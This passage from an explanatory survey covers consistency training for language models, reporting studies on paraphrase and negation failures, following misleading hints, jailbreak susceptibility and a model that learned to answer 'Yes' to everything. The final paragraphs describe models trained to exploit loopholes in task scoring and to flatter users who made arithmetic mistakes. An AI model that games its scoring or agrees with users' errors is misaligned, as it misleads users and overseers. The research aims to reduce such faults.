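GPT-4's strong negation failures fell from 19 to 5 out of 175 pairs, but the improvement did not carry over to paraphrases. Its paraphrase failures rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 questions, which could easily be chance, though GPT-3.5-turbo's also rose. The models are now old, but developers still need to know whether success on some checks carries over to the rest, because they can prompt or train for only a limited number.

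### Training for consistency

A developer can train a model to give the same answer to different versions of an input, but the model can satisfy this goal perfectly by ignoring the input. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma only for consistency, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

They prevented this by also rewarding correct answers:

loss = inconsistency between paraphrases + λ × error on the known answers

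Training reduces the loss, in which λ sets the weight given to accuracy. With λ = 1, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 test questions, while accuracy hardly changed (84.2% before and 82.3% after). On X-rays from a different collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. This method needs questions with known answers, which a tester lacks when nobody can judge the system's output. The developer then has to train on easier questions and hope that the improvement carries over to the hard ones.

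In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer more consistently without using known answers. They put each question to the model in several formats and trained it towards the majority answer. Across 11 sets of questions, the chance that two formats produced different answers fell from 33% to 22%. Average performance also improved, because the majority answer was often right. The gains carried over to formats left out of training. When they trained on one set of questions and tested on another, agreement between formats rose in 64 of 80 combinations.

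When the majority was unreliable, the training made the model more consistent without making it more accurate. On a task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, while the performance score fell from 11.5 to 10.0 out of 100.

Other studies have also used training to make models more consistent. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on paraphrased questions made small models as consistent as much larger ones. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without irrelevant cues, such as leading questions, and it became less susceptible to them.

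In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four consistency training methods to two small models, using multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models follow wrong hints of this kind less often. The effect was weaker on kinds of hint that the training had not included, and one method barely changed how often the Llama model followed those.

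The position of the hint also mattered. In training, the hint always came before the question, and every method removed at least 80% of the influence of wrong hints placed there. When the hint came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28%. Training one method with hints in several positions made it work for hints at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved the benefit for hints at the beginning.

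The training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Whether that is a fault depends on how informative the hint is. If the user is guessing, the model should ignore the hint either way, and the training worked as intended. If the user is a doctor who has examined the patient, the hint is evidence, and the model has become less sensitive to a relevant fact. Gupta and colleagues tried using the correct answers to choose better training targets, but this mostly weakened the training's overall effect. They point to a more promising experiment by other researchers, who made the hints correct half the time and rewarded right answers. Those models still performed well when the hint was right, but this method also requires known answers.

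Consistency training can also spread a fault that the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested it on models they had trained to misbehave. Some exploited loopholes in how tasks were scored, and others agreed with users who had made arithmetic mistakes. Irpan and colleagues' method reduced loophole exploitation by an average of 55 percentage points but increased agreement with mistaken users by 19.

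Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviour that varies between versions of a prompt and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. The models that exploited loopholes did so in many ways, while the agreeable ones nearly always followed the same pattern of validation and praise. Irpan and colleagues started from a model that usually answered well without a misleading cue, so copying those answers helped. In a comparison using other consistency methods, agreement with mistaken users rose by 20 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions already trained on human feedback.

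Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting stable faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.
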